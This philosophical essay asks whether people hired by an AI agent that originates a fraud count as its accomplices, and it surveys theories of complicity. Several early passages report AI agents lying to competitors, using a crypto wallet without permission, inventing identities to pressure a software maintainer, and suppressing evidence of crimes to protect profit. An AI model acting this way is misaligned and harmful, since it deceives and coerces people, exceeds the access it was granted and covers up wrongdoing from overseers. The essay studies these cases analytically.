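# Complicity and AI: can humans be accomplices to an AI system's wrongdoing?

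## What is complicity, and what would it be to help an AI do wrong?

Complicity is a person's responsibility for helping with or joining a wrong that someone else commits. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have developed their ideas about it using human cases, such as the lookout at a burglary or the dealer who sells a gun to a would-be killer. But the wrongdoer could also be an AI agent, a system that plans and takes steps towards a goal with little supervision. An agent with a budget and an internet connection can hire people, so a person can end up doing paid work for a harmful project that no human devised. It is an open question whether that person is an accomplice in the same sense as the lookout.

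### Four helpers

In a hypothetical case, an operator (the person or firm that gives an AI agent its task) asks an agent to earn money lawfully. The agent instead sets up a fake investment scheme, which nobody asked for, and takes $400,000 from 40 people. Some of the work needs a human, so the agent hires four people online, none of whom is under threat.

Ana rents a mailbox for the scheme, with no reason to think it is anything but an ordinary errand. Ben collects sealed parcels for triple the usual pay. He suspects that something is wrong and decides not to ask, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Chloe knows that the investments are fake but signs the company papers for the fee. Dev also knows, but he wants the scheme to succeed, not just the money, and he suggests to the agent ways to improve it.

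All four are helpers in the thin sense that their acts assist the AI's project. Calling them helpers does not settle whether they are to blame. Few people would blame Ana or excuse Dev, but it is surprisingly hard to say what Dev is to blame *for*. If a human swindler had run the scheme, Chloe and Dev would be accomplices to the swindler's fraud. Here the agent came up with the plan, and the operator planned no fraud. If the agent is the author of the fraud, it is unclear what that makes the people who helped it.

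*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes another hypothetical case, in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back to find a pyramid scheme. The agent has hired people through the freelance site Fiverr to establish a company and organise its meetings. The cases researchers have observed so far are milder.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails that AI agents sent one another while running rival vending-machine businesses in a year-long simulation. The agents had instructions to run their businesses profitably, which neither encouraged nor forbade dishonesty. The researchers' classifier marked 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, including some in each of the 20 runs. Most of the marked emails contained plain false statements,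 which could be checked against the simulator's records. Nobody had asked the agents to lie, though lying to a competitor about stock is much less serious than defrauding 40 investors.

Other simulations suggest that whether AI agents misbehave depends a lot on pressure. *CoffeeBench* (2026), in which AI agents run firms in a simulated coffee market, found no misconduct among agents that simply maximised income. None of them traded with its direct rival or even messaged it. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose simulated businesses were losing money. The pressure to recover the losses changed which tools the agents chose, and their ways of doing so were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. The vending study fits this pattern, since the odds of a misaligned email were about 1.6 times as high when stock was low, although this is a correlation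 and may have other causes.

There are real incidents too. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its internal research models had used a cryptocurrency wallet, without permission, to pay the fees for testing an app. The tokens had little real-world value. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes a nastier episode from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent under test, without being told to deceive anyone, invented online identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Neither incident is an investment fraud, but in both the agent itself came up with the illicit means, which is the feature that matters for the invented case.

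### The burglar and the driver

The standard vocabulary for complicity comes from criminal law. In a burglary, for example, one man breaks into a house and steals the jewellery. A second man, who knows the plan, waits in the car and drives him away.

The burglar is the principal, the one who commits the wrong. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Secondary Liability*, defines a principal as someone who carries out the offence with the state of mind it requires. The driver is an accomplice, someone who is complicit in the principal's wrong without being a principal. He never enters the house and takes nothing, but a court can convict and punish him as if he had been the burglar. If he had also gone inside and filled a bag, the two men would be co-principals, who commit a wrong together, each as a full participant.

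Lepora and Goodin make much the same distinctions in morality in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They hold that people who literally cooperate in a wrong are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for the outcome. They consider someone whose involvement contributes nothing, such as a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, less than complicit.

(The word "principal" is a trap for anyone who reads about AI. Writers on AI agents often use it for the person whom an agent works for, who in the invented case is the operator. The criminal-law sense has nothing to do with that. A principal in a crime is whoever commits it.)

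The driver's responsibility is derivative, meaning that it depends on a wrong that someone else commits. If the burglar changes his mind and goes home before breaking in, there is no burglary for the driver to be an accomplice to, though the driver may still be charged with something else. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, observes that complicity is not a crime in its own right. If the burglary goes ahead, the driver is guilty of burglary because he was complicit in it.

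Bazargan-Forward also separates derivative liability from vicarious liability, where a person who has done nothing wrong is held liable for what someone else did because of a formal relationship, as a parent may be for a child. The driver, by contrast, chose to help. Justia's *Derivative Responsibility in Criminal Law Cases*, a plain-language legal guide, describes accomplices as people who intentionally help or encourage someone else's crime, and gives getaway drivers and lookouts as examples.

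An accomplice need not share the principal's aim. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, describes a gun trader who knows that a customer wants a weapon to kill a particular man. The trader has no wish for the man to die, but she sells the gun, and the customer kills him. She is not guilty of murder as a principal, because she neither killed anyone nor intended a death, but she is guilty of it as an accomplice. Kaiserman thinks this is unjust, because nobody should be convicted of a crime they did not commit, and wants to abolish the rule.

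Like the gun trader, Chloe knows what she is assisting, takes the money and has no particular wish for the result. Dev goes further because he wants the result. Whether that makes him more complicit, or complicit in a different way, depends on whether complicity rests on causing, intending or something else, which philosophers dispute. Chloe differs from the trader in one respect, which is that her customer is a piece of software rather than a man who committed murder.

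### Harm, wrong, blame and liability

"Responsible" can mean at least four different things: causing a harm, acting wrongly, being to blame, and being legally liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) notes that the usual notion of responsibility includes both causing harm and being blameworthy for causing it. Conflating the four senses matters little with human wrongdoers, because all four tend to apply together, but they may not with an AI agent.

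Something can cause harm without having a mind, as when a hailstorm ruins a harvest. Ana's mailbox may have helped the scheme take people's money, but that alone doesn't show that she was at fault.

People can also do wrong and deserve blame without causing harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* recounts an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a group of people all drink too much and drive home. Only one of them hits and injures somebody, but all of them acted wrongly, and some of those who got home safely may be more to blame than the driver who crashed, if they were drunker or drove less carefully.

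The distinction between acting wrongly and being to blame is harder to draw, and it matters most for AI. In Kaiserman's example, someone helps a man commit an intentional killing, and the killer then proves that he was criminally insane. The court cannot convict the killer, but in Kaiserman's view he has still committed murder, because he did the prohibited act with the prohibited intention. His insanity only excuses him, which means that it removes his culpability, or blame for the act, but the act is still wrong. The helper can therefore still be an accomplice to murder.

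Finally, legal liability does not always coincide with the other three. Some legal systems make parents pay for damage their young children do, even if the parents were not at fault. And many wrongs, like breaking a promise to a friend, normally create no legal liability.

The same four questions apply to the AI agent. It caused harm, because 40 people lost money through what it did. It is not legally liable because, as Krook explains, the law treats it as software or property, with no legal personality and no capacity for a guilty mind. The two moral questions, whether the agent acted wrongly and whether it is to blame, lead to the dispute over whether an AI system can be a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does.

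The two questions might also have different answers. An AI system could conceivably be like the insane killer, who does wrong but can't be blamed, or like the hailstorm, which does no wrong. An accomplice's responsibility depends on there being a wrong, so which comparison is closer matters a lot for whether Chloe and Dev are responsible as accomplices.

### Three roles for the AI

Much of what people call AI crime raises no such difficulty, because the wrongdoer is a human being who uses the AI as a tool. In an example from Bazargan-Forward that predates AI agents, a man builds a machine to kill his enemy, and it succeeds even though it works only 60 percent of the time. The builder is the killer, and no one would ask whether the machine is guilty. Likewise, a swindler who designs a fraud and has an AI agent carry it out is the one who commits the fraud. Anyone who knowingly helps is the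 swindler's accomplice, and the existing concept of complicity applies unchanged. Krook calls only this scenario straightforward among those he analyses.

An AI system can also help a person commit a crime, as a human accomplice might. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise". Krook thinks a human who had said such things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, the English legal term for an accomplice.

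Help can also come after the wrongdoing. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents that had been given the overriding goal of company profit, in a scenario where a chief executive had silenced a whistleblowing employee. Some of the models reasoned explicitly about fraud and murder, then suppressed the evidence and cited profitability as the justification. In both examples a person commits the crime, and the AI's role is roughly that of the getaway driver.

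The invented case reverses those positions. The AI comes up with the harmful plan, and humans help. Only this third role raises the question of whether humans can be accomplices to an AI system's wrongdoing.

The AI's role depends on where the plan comes from, not on how much of the work it does. An agent that performs every step of a fraud its operator designed is still the operator's tool. The same agent can also change roles. Krook considers a case in which a user sets an agent to commit one crime and the agent commits an unrelated one, which the user neither intended nor foresaw. The agent is the source of the second crime. The reverse can also happen. If Dev's suggestions grew until he was directing the scheme, the agent would become his tool and he would be a principal in his own right.

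The people who do the work often can't tell which role the AI is playing. A helper sees a job advertisement and some messages, and a human swindler may or may not be behind them. Krook treats the case where nobody can identify the user as a separate scenario because the hired helpers may then be the only people the police can find. The invented case is simplified so that there is no hidden swindler. If there were one, Chloe and Dev would just be that person's accomplices, and the difficulty would disappear.

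Krook concludes that a crime like this one leaves a responsibility gap, a machine-caused harm for which no one seems properly responsible. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the agent cannot be held liable in law. The hired people are liable only if they knew. Ana did not know, and Ben's case raises separate problems, but Chloe and Dev knew, so on Krook's analysis they at least would be liable.

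That is plausible, but it leaves open what they would be liable for. Chloe signed papers she knew were part of a fraud, and she can be held liable for that as her own act. To be liable as an accomplice for the whole fraud, which took $400,000, she needs a principal. The Crown Prosecution Service accepts in its guidance that prosecutors cannot always identify the principal in an offence, but it assumes that every offence has one. In Chloe's case, the AI is easy to identify, but it is doubtful whether it can commit a wrong at all.

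Complicity seems to need a wrongdoer to be complicit with. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be one.

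## What makes a helper complicit: causing, intending or something else?

What makes a helper complicit determines what conditions the wrongdoer must meet. The question of what makes a helper complicit is easier to study when the wrongdoer is human, so suppose for now that a human swindler runs the investment scheme and hires the same four people.

The two obvious explanations of Chloe's responsibility are that the company papers she signed helped bring about the fraud and that she chose to take part in it. Normally both are true, and it hardly matters which one makes her responsible. The distinction matters when her help makes no difference to the fraud. For example, the swindler might have had a set of forged papers that would have worked just as well, or he might have put Chloe's papers in a drawer and never used them. Much of the philosophical argument is about cases like these.

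### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, defends the causal explanation. He starts from Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave man may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them in through him. The remark puzzles Gardner, who concludes that a lie can't come through the man if it is coming anyway and nothing he does affects it. In his view, every accomplice makes a causal difference, as every principal does, but the accomplice makes it by affecting what the principal does.

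Gardner argues that this doesn't turn accomplices into principals, because killing is narrower than causing death. To kill someone is to cause their death other than by contributing to somebody else's killing. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in without food kills the child, but a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child is at most complicit in the killing. Someone who pays a hitman also causes a death, but does so by contributing to the hitman's killing, and is therefore an accomplice.

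Gardner calls acts like killing "nonproxyable", meaning that nobody can perform them by getting another person to do so. He borrows the term from the legal scholar Sanford Kadish and applies it to more cases than Kadish did. Gardner counts deceit as nonproxyable, so if the swindler in a fraud tells all the lies, Chloe contributes to the deception of the investors but doesn't deceive them herself.

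The hitman suits this account well, because without the customer there would have been no killing. Unneeded help is harder. A burglar borrows some tools and uses them, but he would have got in without them. The lender seems to have added no burglary to the world. Gardner answers that she did add one, the burglary with her tools, and removed another, the burglary that would have happened without them. The two don't cancel out, because she contributed to one and not to the other. She could cite the burglary she removed in her defence only if avoiding it had been part of her reason for lending the tools. (He says much the same to an arms dealer who pleads that somebody else would have made the sale.)

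This seems right about help that the principal uses but doesn't need, but not about help he never uses. Gardner thinks English law is right to require that assistance actually assist, and he compares failed assistance to attempted murder, which may be very wrong but isn't murder. So if the swindler never uses Chloe's papers and isn't encouraged by having them, she has tried but failed to become an accomplice.

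On Gardner's account, the principal, here the hitman, must be a responsible agent, with his own reasons to respond to and his own wrongs to justify or excuse. Gardner objects to calling the customer the killer because that would erase the hitman's role as a responsible agent. If the hitman were not a responsible agent, the objection would not apply, and neither would the reason for calling the customer an accomplice.

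### Help that changes nothing

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that an accomplice need not have caused anything in the particular case. In one of his examples, a New Zealand prosecution from 1987, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, he went and stood watch outside without telling them, ready to shout if the police came. Somebody else shouted first. The appeal court found that the burglary was already over when Larkin arrived, so it convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. But Kutz says Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had arrived in time, even though the burglars didn't know he was there and he never had to warn them.

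In the older American case of Judge Tally, the judge's brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, set out to kill a man named Ross. Someone telegraphed a warning to Ross, and Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver it. The Skeltons killed Ross, and nobody could show that the warning would have saved him. The Alabama court held that depriving Ross of "a single chance of life" was enough to make Tally complicit.

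Kutz thinks the court was right about Tally's guilt but wrong if it thought he caused Ross's death. He tests the case against the two leading theories of causation. On the counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. On the regularity theory, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the effect. If the Skeltons would have killed Ross whether or not the warning arrived, the killing was overdetermined, and Tally's message did not cause it on either theory. The same would be true of a spare rifle, had Tally handed them one in case theirs jammed.

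Encouragement raises the opposite problem, which Kutz calls underdetermination. Suppose someone shouts "Make sure you get the good stuff!" at burglars who have already made up their minds. The shout may have steadied them, or they may have ignored it. Human deliberation is too hard to read for a court to tell which, and there may be no regular link between what people hear and what they decide. Yet common-law courts convict the speaker if the principal heard the words and the speaker meant them as encouragement.

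A defender of causation can try describing the crime more specifically. A burglary with Larkin in the street is a different event from a burglary without him, so he made a difference. Kutz points out that this argument would show that almost anything made a difference. If someone says hello to a murderer on his way to the murder, the crime becomes a murder preceded by a greeting, but the greeting did not contribute to it. Gardner doesn't quite make this argument, since he starts from help that really did help. But he then needs to explain what "really helping" is when the crime would have happened anyway, and he mostly takes it for granted.

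Kutz does give causation a role. Lawmakers have to decide which kinds of conduct count as assistance, and they reasonably pick kinds that tend to make crimes more likely or more successful. A court then only has to ask whether the helper's act *could* have contributed and whether the helper had the required state of mind. The papers in the drawer could have been useful, so on this view Chloe is an accomplice to the fraud.

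Kutz says more about that state of mind in his earlier book, *Complicity* (2000). Its central idea, as Atenasio (2018) explains in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, is the participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does. Someone with this intention has a conception of the collective goal and sees their own act as helping to reach it. Kutz's main example is the firebombing of Dresden. Few of the airmen could say that their own absence would have saved the city. Kutz holds that each is nonetheless accountable for the whole firebombing, because each acted on an intention to do his part in it.

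Kutz argues that this principle fits common moral practice and takes seriously the position of the victims, who suffer no less because many people caused the harm. He also argues that when people's participatory intentions overlap, what each person does expresses the will of the others. Atenasio finds none of these reasons persuasive. A victim could consistently want only the planners to bear responsibility. Thirty people who all believe that it is raining in Seattle have overlapping beliefs, but nobody thinks that each person's belief expresses the will of the others. Atenasio also asks about a baker who supplies bread to the bomber crews and thinks of this as his contribution to destroying Dresden. Kutz's principle seems to make him responsible for mass murder, although he has never met the crews and has no authority over them. This is probably the hardest case for an account based on participatory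 intention, because the baker has the intention and it is still difficult to believe that he is responsible for mass murder.

### Can an idle intention make anyone liable?

In *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, Jensen (2018) makes a more direct attack, arguing that an intention with no causal effect cannot make anybody seriously liable. Jensen's target is an example from a 2013 paper by Bazargan-Forward on liability in war. A criminal mastermind recruits five people to rob a bank, all of whom know that the plan includes killing the witnesses. One recruit, J, is the lookout, but she falls asleep. The robbery goes ahead just as it would have without her, and two witnesses die. Many people would think it permissible to kill J if that had been the only way to save them. Since J caused nothing, this suggests that she is liable because of the plan she joined.

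Jensen replies that J did cause something. The other robbers believed they had a lookout, which presumably emboldened them. The mastermind must also have seen some use in a lookout, or she wouldn't have hired one. Jensen therefore changes the example so that everyone knows in advance that J will sleep through the robbery, and nobody takes comfort from her presence. In that case, it is hard to see why she should be any more liable than if she had stayed in bed at home. If some blame remains, Jensen attributes it to her failure to call the police, an omission that made a difference.

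Jensen treats a firing squad in the same way. Five gang members shoot an innocent prisoner, but one of them has a practice round because of a mix-up. Jensen agrees that she is to blame, because she tried to kill and knowingly made herself part of a threat. But if she had known that her rifle would not fire, she might as well have been pointing a wooden stick.

I can't be the case, though, that this refutes Kutz outright.

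Kutz's 2007 paper predates the objection but suggests a reply. In it, Kutz requires both an intention and an act of a kind that could have helped. A lookout whom everybody expects to be asleep doesn't meet the second condition. Jensen counts responsibility for a threat as a form of causal responsibility, so Jensen and Kutz agree that the shooter with the practice round is to blame.

They disagree about what she is to blame for. Jensen's reasons support blame for an attempt and a threat, while Kutz would hold her accountable for the death. Kutz's main argument is about luck. Suppose that a break in the wire had stopped Tally's telegram and the Skeltons had killed Ross anyway. Tally would have behaved in the same way, so it seems arbitrary to let him off. This is a good argument for treating Tally the same in both cases, but it doesn't show that he shares in a murder in either, since one could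 instead treat him in both as having attempted to help. Jensen is also asking who may be killed in war, and an intention too weak to justify killing someone might still justify blame.

In Kutz's book, the other participants must have intentions that overlap with the helper's. The 2007 paper sets a weaker requirement. Larkin's burglars meant to commit a burglary but had no intentions about Larkin. Encouragement still requires a principal with a mind that can register it, and Kutz notes that shouting "shoot him!" at a deaf person does not make anyone an accomplice. Kadish required the principal to have free will, but Kutz requires only that nothing the helper does settles what the principal will decide.

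### Acting on someone else's behalf

Bazargan-Forward thinks that causation explains more than Kutz allows, but not everything. In one of his examples, a man uses a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. In another, the man asks a friend to kill his enemy, thinking there is a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it, and the friend does. Bazargan-Forward considers the man responsible on exactly the same basis in both examples, because he culpably caused a death. Gardner would object that only the friend killed anybody, but Bazargan-Forward regards this as a fact about the word "kill". Similarly, someone who pays another person to lie has not lied, but morally he has done much the same thing.

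If that is right, most accomplices are responsible for what they culpably cause, and derivative responsibility is unnecessary. Bazargan-Forward reserves it for cases where causation can't explain an accomplice's responsibility. For example, a villain asks the criminal underworld for donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds of people send small sums, which add up to far more than she needs, and the assassin carries out the murder. No single donation was necessary, and any given donor's money may never have been spent, yet every donor seems to share responsibility for the murder.

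His explanation is that the villain acts at the donors' behest. She has in effect promised to use their money to hire an assassin, and they accept the promise by donating. They would have grounds for complaint if she spent it on a holiday. Bazargan-Forward calls this an agency-relation, and he holds that a person can be liable for what someone else foreseeably does under it, whether or not the person caused it. The relation is stronger when the parties think of themselves as acting for each other, when more is at stake, and when the agreement is firmer. A stronger relation makes the person liable for more of what the other does, and more heavily.

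To show that causation isn't needed, Bazargan-Forward imagines a disabled man who asks an acquaintance to clean his front yard. She agrees. Later she drives past the yard without realising it is the one she promised to clean. She cleans it because she can't stand the mess, and recklessly damages the neighbours' prized orchids. Bazargan-Forward thinks the man is liable for the damage because she did what he had asked, even though his request played no part in her doing it. This is the hardest case for his account, and I doubt many readers will agree with him.

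Someone could fairly reply that she cleaned the yard by her own choice and the orchids are her responsibility. The assassination fund is a more convincing example, but its donors also meant to bring about a murder, so Kutz can explain it too.

The person who becomes liable is the one on whose behalf somebody acts, such as a donor or a customer. A hired helper like Chloe is the one doing the acting. The swindler asked for her help and she agreed, which may make him answerable for what she does but doesn't obviously make her answerable for what he does. Bazargan-Forward does say that people who intentionally cooperate can each become liable for the others' acts, which would fit Dev. Chloe's complicity probably has to be explained mostly in the ordinary causal way.

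What Bazargan-Forward requires of the wrongdoer therefore depends on why the helper is responsible. If the helper's responsibility is causal, he requires almost nothing of the wrongdoer, since he treats the friend and the machine alike. If it rests on an agency-relation, the wrongdoer must be able to accept a request or make a promise, and must owe the other party something as a result.

Atenasio develops a similar idea called authorization. You authorize someone when you signal that you are willing to have them act on your behalf or further your aims. When Clytemnestra hires Aegisthus to kill her husband, she is to blame for the killing as well as the hiring. She would not be to blame for the killing if Aegisthus had decided on it alone. An agreement can change who is responsible for an act, much as a homeowner's consent can make someone a guest rather than a trespasser.

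Most wrongdoers never say "I authorize you", so Atenasio adds tacit authorization. If four people rob a bank under a plan that includes shooting a guard, and one of them shoots him, the getaway driver has authorized the shooting by playing a large enough part in the plan. Atenasio suggests three requirements for tacit authorization: the person joined the plan intentionally and without coercion, knew enough about it, and contributed substantially. The Dresden baker would normally not meet these requirements.

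A helper might try to avoid responsibility by saying outright that he authorizes nothing. Suppose a husband leaves a pile of money on a hitman's table and says that he would love his wife to be dead, that he isn't asking for anything, and that he would like the money back if she lives. Atenasio answers that the husband's conduct overrides a disclaimer he makes in bad faith. That is surely right, but it raises a problem for the theory. If a person's conduct can authorize what his words expressly refuse to authorize, it is less clear that an agreement transfers the responsibility, and more tempting to say that knowingly paying for a murder is enough.

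Atenasio, like Lepora and Goodin, reserves the word "complicity" for something milder. In this usage, an accomplice is to blame only for his or her own contribution, while someone who has authorized the wrong is "co-responsible" for everything done under the plan. Chloe therefore answers for the $400,000 if signing the papers was a substantial part of a plan she had joined, but only for the signing if she sold a service without joining the plan.

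Authorization requires someone who can act on another's behalf and can reasonably take the other person's conduct as permission to do so. Atenasio describes the whole problem as one of answering for another agent's free and intentional actions.

### Saying nothing

Some apparent accomplices neither cause the wrong nor intend to take part in it. In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Donohue (2024) imagines Benedict, a director of a corporation that is doing something seriously wrong. He knows about it but says nothing to the other directors, the regulators or the press. Benedict seems complicit even if a protest would have changed nothing and he has no wish to further the company's activities.

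Donohue argues that people have duties concerning one another's moral reasoning. They shouldn't lie or manipulate, they should sometimes object, and they should take reasonable care that their conduct doesn't create or confirm false beliefs. Someone who fails in such a duty with respect to a wrong is complicit in that wrong, which Donohue calls deliberative complicity. Benedict is complicit because his position on the board gave him a duty to speak and he didn't.

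Driver (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that staying silent can seem wrong even when one reasonably believes that challenging a speaker would have no effect on that person or anybody else. Donohue agrees, and adds that people are often too quick to assume that others won't listen. This is plausible, but it supports only part of the theory, because Benedict may have failed in a duty to object, and deserve blame for that, without sharing responsibility for what the corporation did. Gardner accepts that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone complicit in it, but would not count silence that made no difference as complicity.

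The getaway driver poses the opposite problem, because her complicity seems to come from driving, even if she said nothing to anyone. Donohue argues that actions also express views. Helping the robbery is a reason to drive only if the robbery is permissible, so she had to consider whether it was when deciding whether to drive. By driving, she therefore acts as though the robbery were permissible. A driver who is innocently unaware of the plan doesn't do this, but Donohue says that one who could easily have found out and avoided asking so as to keep deniability does. Ben's case is very similar to that second driver's.

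The account looks weakest when the driver spends the whole journey explaining why robbing banks is wrong, then waits outside with the engine running. Donohue still thinks she is complicit, and takes other people's uncertainty as a sign that complicity and deliberative failure are linked. But many people will be sure she is complicit. She knowingly drove a robber to a robbery, which seems to explain her complicity better than any message her driving conveyed.

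*The scylla and charybdis of paternalism and moral complicity* (Donohue, 2025) is about the tension between correcting other people and respecting their right to make up their own minds. The tension arises because Donohue's theory treats the principal as someone who reasons. On this view, the principal's act must be wrongful, and the helper should regard the principal as an agent who can respond to reasons, not as an object whose behaviour one merely predicts. Part of the duty might still apply if the principal were not such an agent, since careless conduct can also mislead bystanders.

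### Wanting the crime or only knowing about it

Chloe and Dev both know what they are helping with, but only Dev wants it to succeed. Whether this difference affects their guilt is one of the oldest disputes in the law of complicity.

American law usually requires an accomplice to intend the crime. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, makes a helper an accomplice only if their "purpose" is to promote the crime or make it easier to commit. Kutz traces the same idea to a 1938 federal judgment, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in the venture "as something he wishes to bring about". New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, *Accomplice*, repeat the Code's wording, while Hawaii's statute uses "intention" instead of "purpose".

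Dev clearly meets this test, but Chloe may not. A prosecutor could argue that she wanted the fraud to go ahead because her fee depended on it. That argument is weak if she would have been just as happy to take the money for papers that nobody used. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, some American jurisdictions soften the rule in such cases by letting a court infer the intent to further a serious crime from the helper's knowledge that the crime will happen with their assistance.

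The argument for requiring purpose is that almost anything can count as help. A principal has to do something specific, like burning a building or taking property, but an accomplice may only have given someone a lift or sold them a ladder. Kutz says that a main function of the mental requirement is to limit liability across this enormous range of conduct. A shopkeeper who suspects half her customers of planning crimes should not become an accomplice to the crimes they commit. The argument for requiring only knowledge is that Chloe, unlike the shopkeeper, knows of a particular fraud and supplies what is needed for it. It seems too generous to let her off because she doesn't care whether it succeeds.

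Kutz wrote in 2007 that knowledge was then enough for complicity in English law. The courts had gone further for crimes committed in the course of other crimes. Under *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), a person who joined in one crime and foresaw that a companion might commit another was also guilty of the second if the companion committed it. So a burglar could be guilty of murder because he had foreseen that his partner might kill, although the partner would be guilty of murder only if he intended to kill or cause serious injury.

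In *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that this had been a mistake. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. A jury may treat foresight as evidence of that intention, but not as a substitute for it. This test is still less demanding than the American one, because a person can intend to help without wanting the crime to happen. Kaiserman's gun trader may have intended to assist her customer even if she cared only about the price. Chloe is probably as guilty as Dev by that standard, though a judge might well sentence them differently.

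Scholars are no closer to agreement than the courts. In *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, Capps lists writers who think the helper must intend the crime, others who think knowledge is enough, at least one who would accept recklessness, and several who reject all three. Recklessness would cover Ben, who suspected something and collected the parcels anyway. Capps thinks the disagreement persists because no state of mind can make one person responsible for what another does. He would abolish accomplice liability and judge helpers by their own acts and states of mind. Kaiserman would also abolish it but would create new offences in its place, while Capps thinks existing crimes would be enough if they were properly defined.

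These proposals also differ in how much they require of the principal. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice is an accomplice of "another person in the commission of an offense", so there must be an offence and a person who commits it. Capps's view requires much less, since Chloe would answer only for what Chloe did.

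## How do contributing, facilitating and taking part jointly differ?

Courts mostly have to decide whether someone is an accomplice, but accomplices can differ widely in what they do. One may have lent a ladder while another planned half the robbery. Chloe and Dev aren't much alike either, even if a court would convict them both. Comparing them is easier if we assume for a little longer that the swindler is human.

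In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas listed nine ways of sharing in someone else's wrong. The list comes from *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken*, an article in his *Summa Theologiae* about who, besides the thief, must pay a victim back. Aquinas answers that anyone who was a cause of the theft must do so. People can be a direct cause by commanding the theft, advising it, consenting to it, flattering the thief, "receiving" him (giving him shelter or any other help) or taking part. They can be an indirect cause by keeping silent, not preventing the theft or not denouncing it, but only if they were able and obliged to stop it.

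The nine don't all create the same debt. A person must always repay if they command a theft, give consent that the theft needed, assist the thief, join in and take a share, or, as an official, neglect a duty to stop it. Advice and flattery often change nothing, so the adviser owes money only if the theft probably resulted from the advice. Whoever commanded the theft should pay first, then whoever carried it out, then the others, and the victim can't collect the same loss twice.

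This has an odd result for the investment scheme. Chloe assisted the swindler, so she would always have to repay. Dev's suggestions count as advice, so he would have to repay only if they probably caused investors to lose money. Yet most people would think Dev the worse of the two. This is because Aquinas is working out who must repay a loss, and his list doesn't rank how much blame each helper deserves.

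### Condoning, enabling and facilitating

Mellema (2011), in *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, uses Aquinas's list to argue that people can be morally complicit without being legally complicit. In one of his cases, a murder in Michigan, the killer's sister had known for months that her brother meant to hurt the victim, and her husband drove him to the scene. She told nobody, but American law doesn't make people accomplices just for staying silent. She went to jail because she gave her brother a phone three days after the murder, allegedly to help him avoid arrest. Mellema then imagines that she had instead baked him a cake and praised him for the killing. This would be condoning, and he thinks she would deserve at least a little blame for it.

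She probably would, but it is hard to see how a cake could make her complicit in the murder, since the victim was already dead. Mellema's later book, *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016), requires an accomplice to do something that contributes to the wrong. The book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this doesn't fit with counting people who cover for a wrongdoer afterwards as accomplices. They may contribute to a second wrong, such as the wrongdoer's escape from justice, but they act too late to contribute to the first.

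Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, allow that condoning a wrong can contribute to later wrongs of the same kind, because forgiveness may help to keep a practice going. If a friend toasts the swindler's success and this encourages the swindler to start another scheme, the friend has contributed to the new scheme but not to the old one, whose 40 victims had already lost their money.

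Mellema's book also distinguishes enabling a wrong from facilitating it. Someone who sells an assassin a rifle enables the killing, because the assassin needs the rifle. Someone who tells him the best place to shoot from facilitates the killing, because the advice makes it easier. Which person's help matters more depends on the circumstances. If every shop in town sells rifles and only the adviser knows which window overlooks the route, the adviser's help matters more. The reviewer points out that both cases are puzzling, because the assassin might have bought a rifle from another dealer and might have found a good enough spot unaided.

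Enabling and facilitating are both ways of contributing. The labels describe the kind of help and are a poor guide to how much it mattered. Chloe's papers enable the fraud if the swindler can't open a bank account without a registered company, while Dev's suggestions facilitate it.

### Being part of the wrong

Lepora and Goodin distinguish sharply between contributing to a wrong and being one of the people who commit it. A co-principal's act is part of the wrong itself, while an accomplice's act only helps to cause it. In an assassination, the sniper's shot is part of the wrong. Someone who smuggles the rifle past the guards only contributes to it, and is therefore an accomplice even if the killing could not have happened without their help.

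Co-principals needn't all do the same thing. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Joseph Reagle's summary of their book, gives the example of a bank robbery. The lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals along with the people holding the guns, since they have all made the plan their own and carry out different parts of it. In law, the driver is usually classed as an accomplice instead. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint also follows the robbers' plan, but hasn't adopted it. Lepora and Goodin call the teller complicit but blameless.

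Lepora and Goodin apply these categories to the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994 to 1996. Members of the armed forces who had committed the genocide fled into neighbouring countries with mainly Hutu refugees, whom they used as human shields. Lepora and Goodin class the commanders who did this as co-principals, along with radio journalists who approved of the plan and fitted their broadcasts to it. They class the government of Zaire as a collaborator because it helped by letting the perpetrators in with heavy weapons but did not itself use anyone as a shield.

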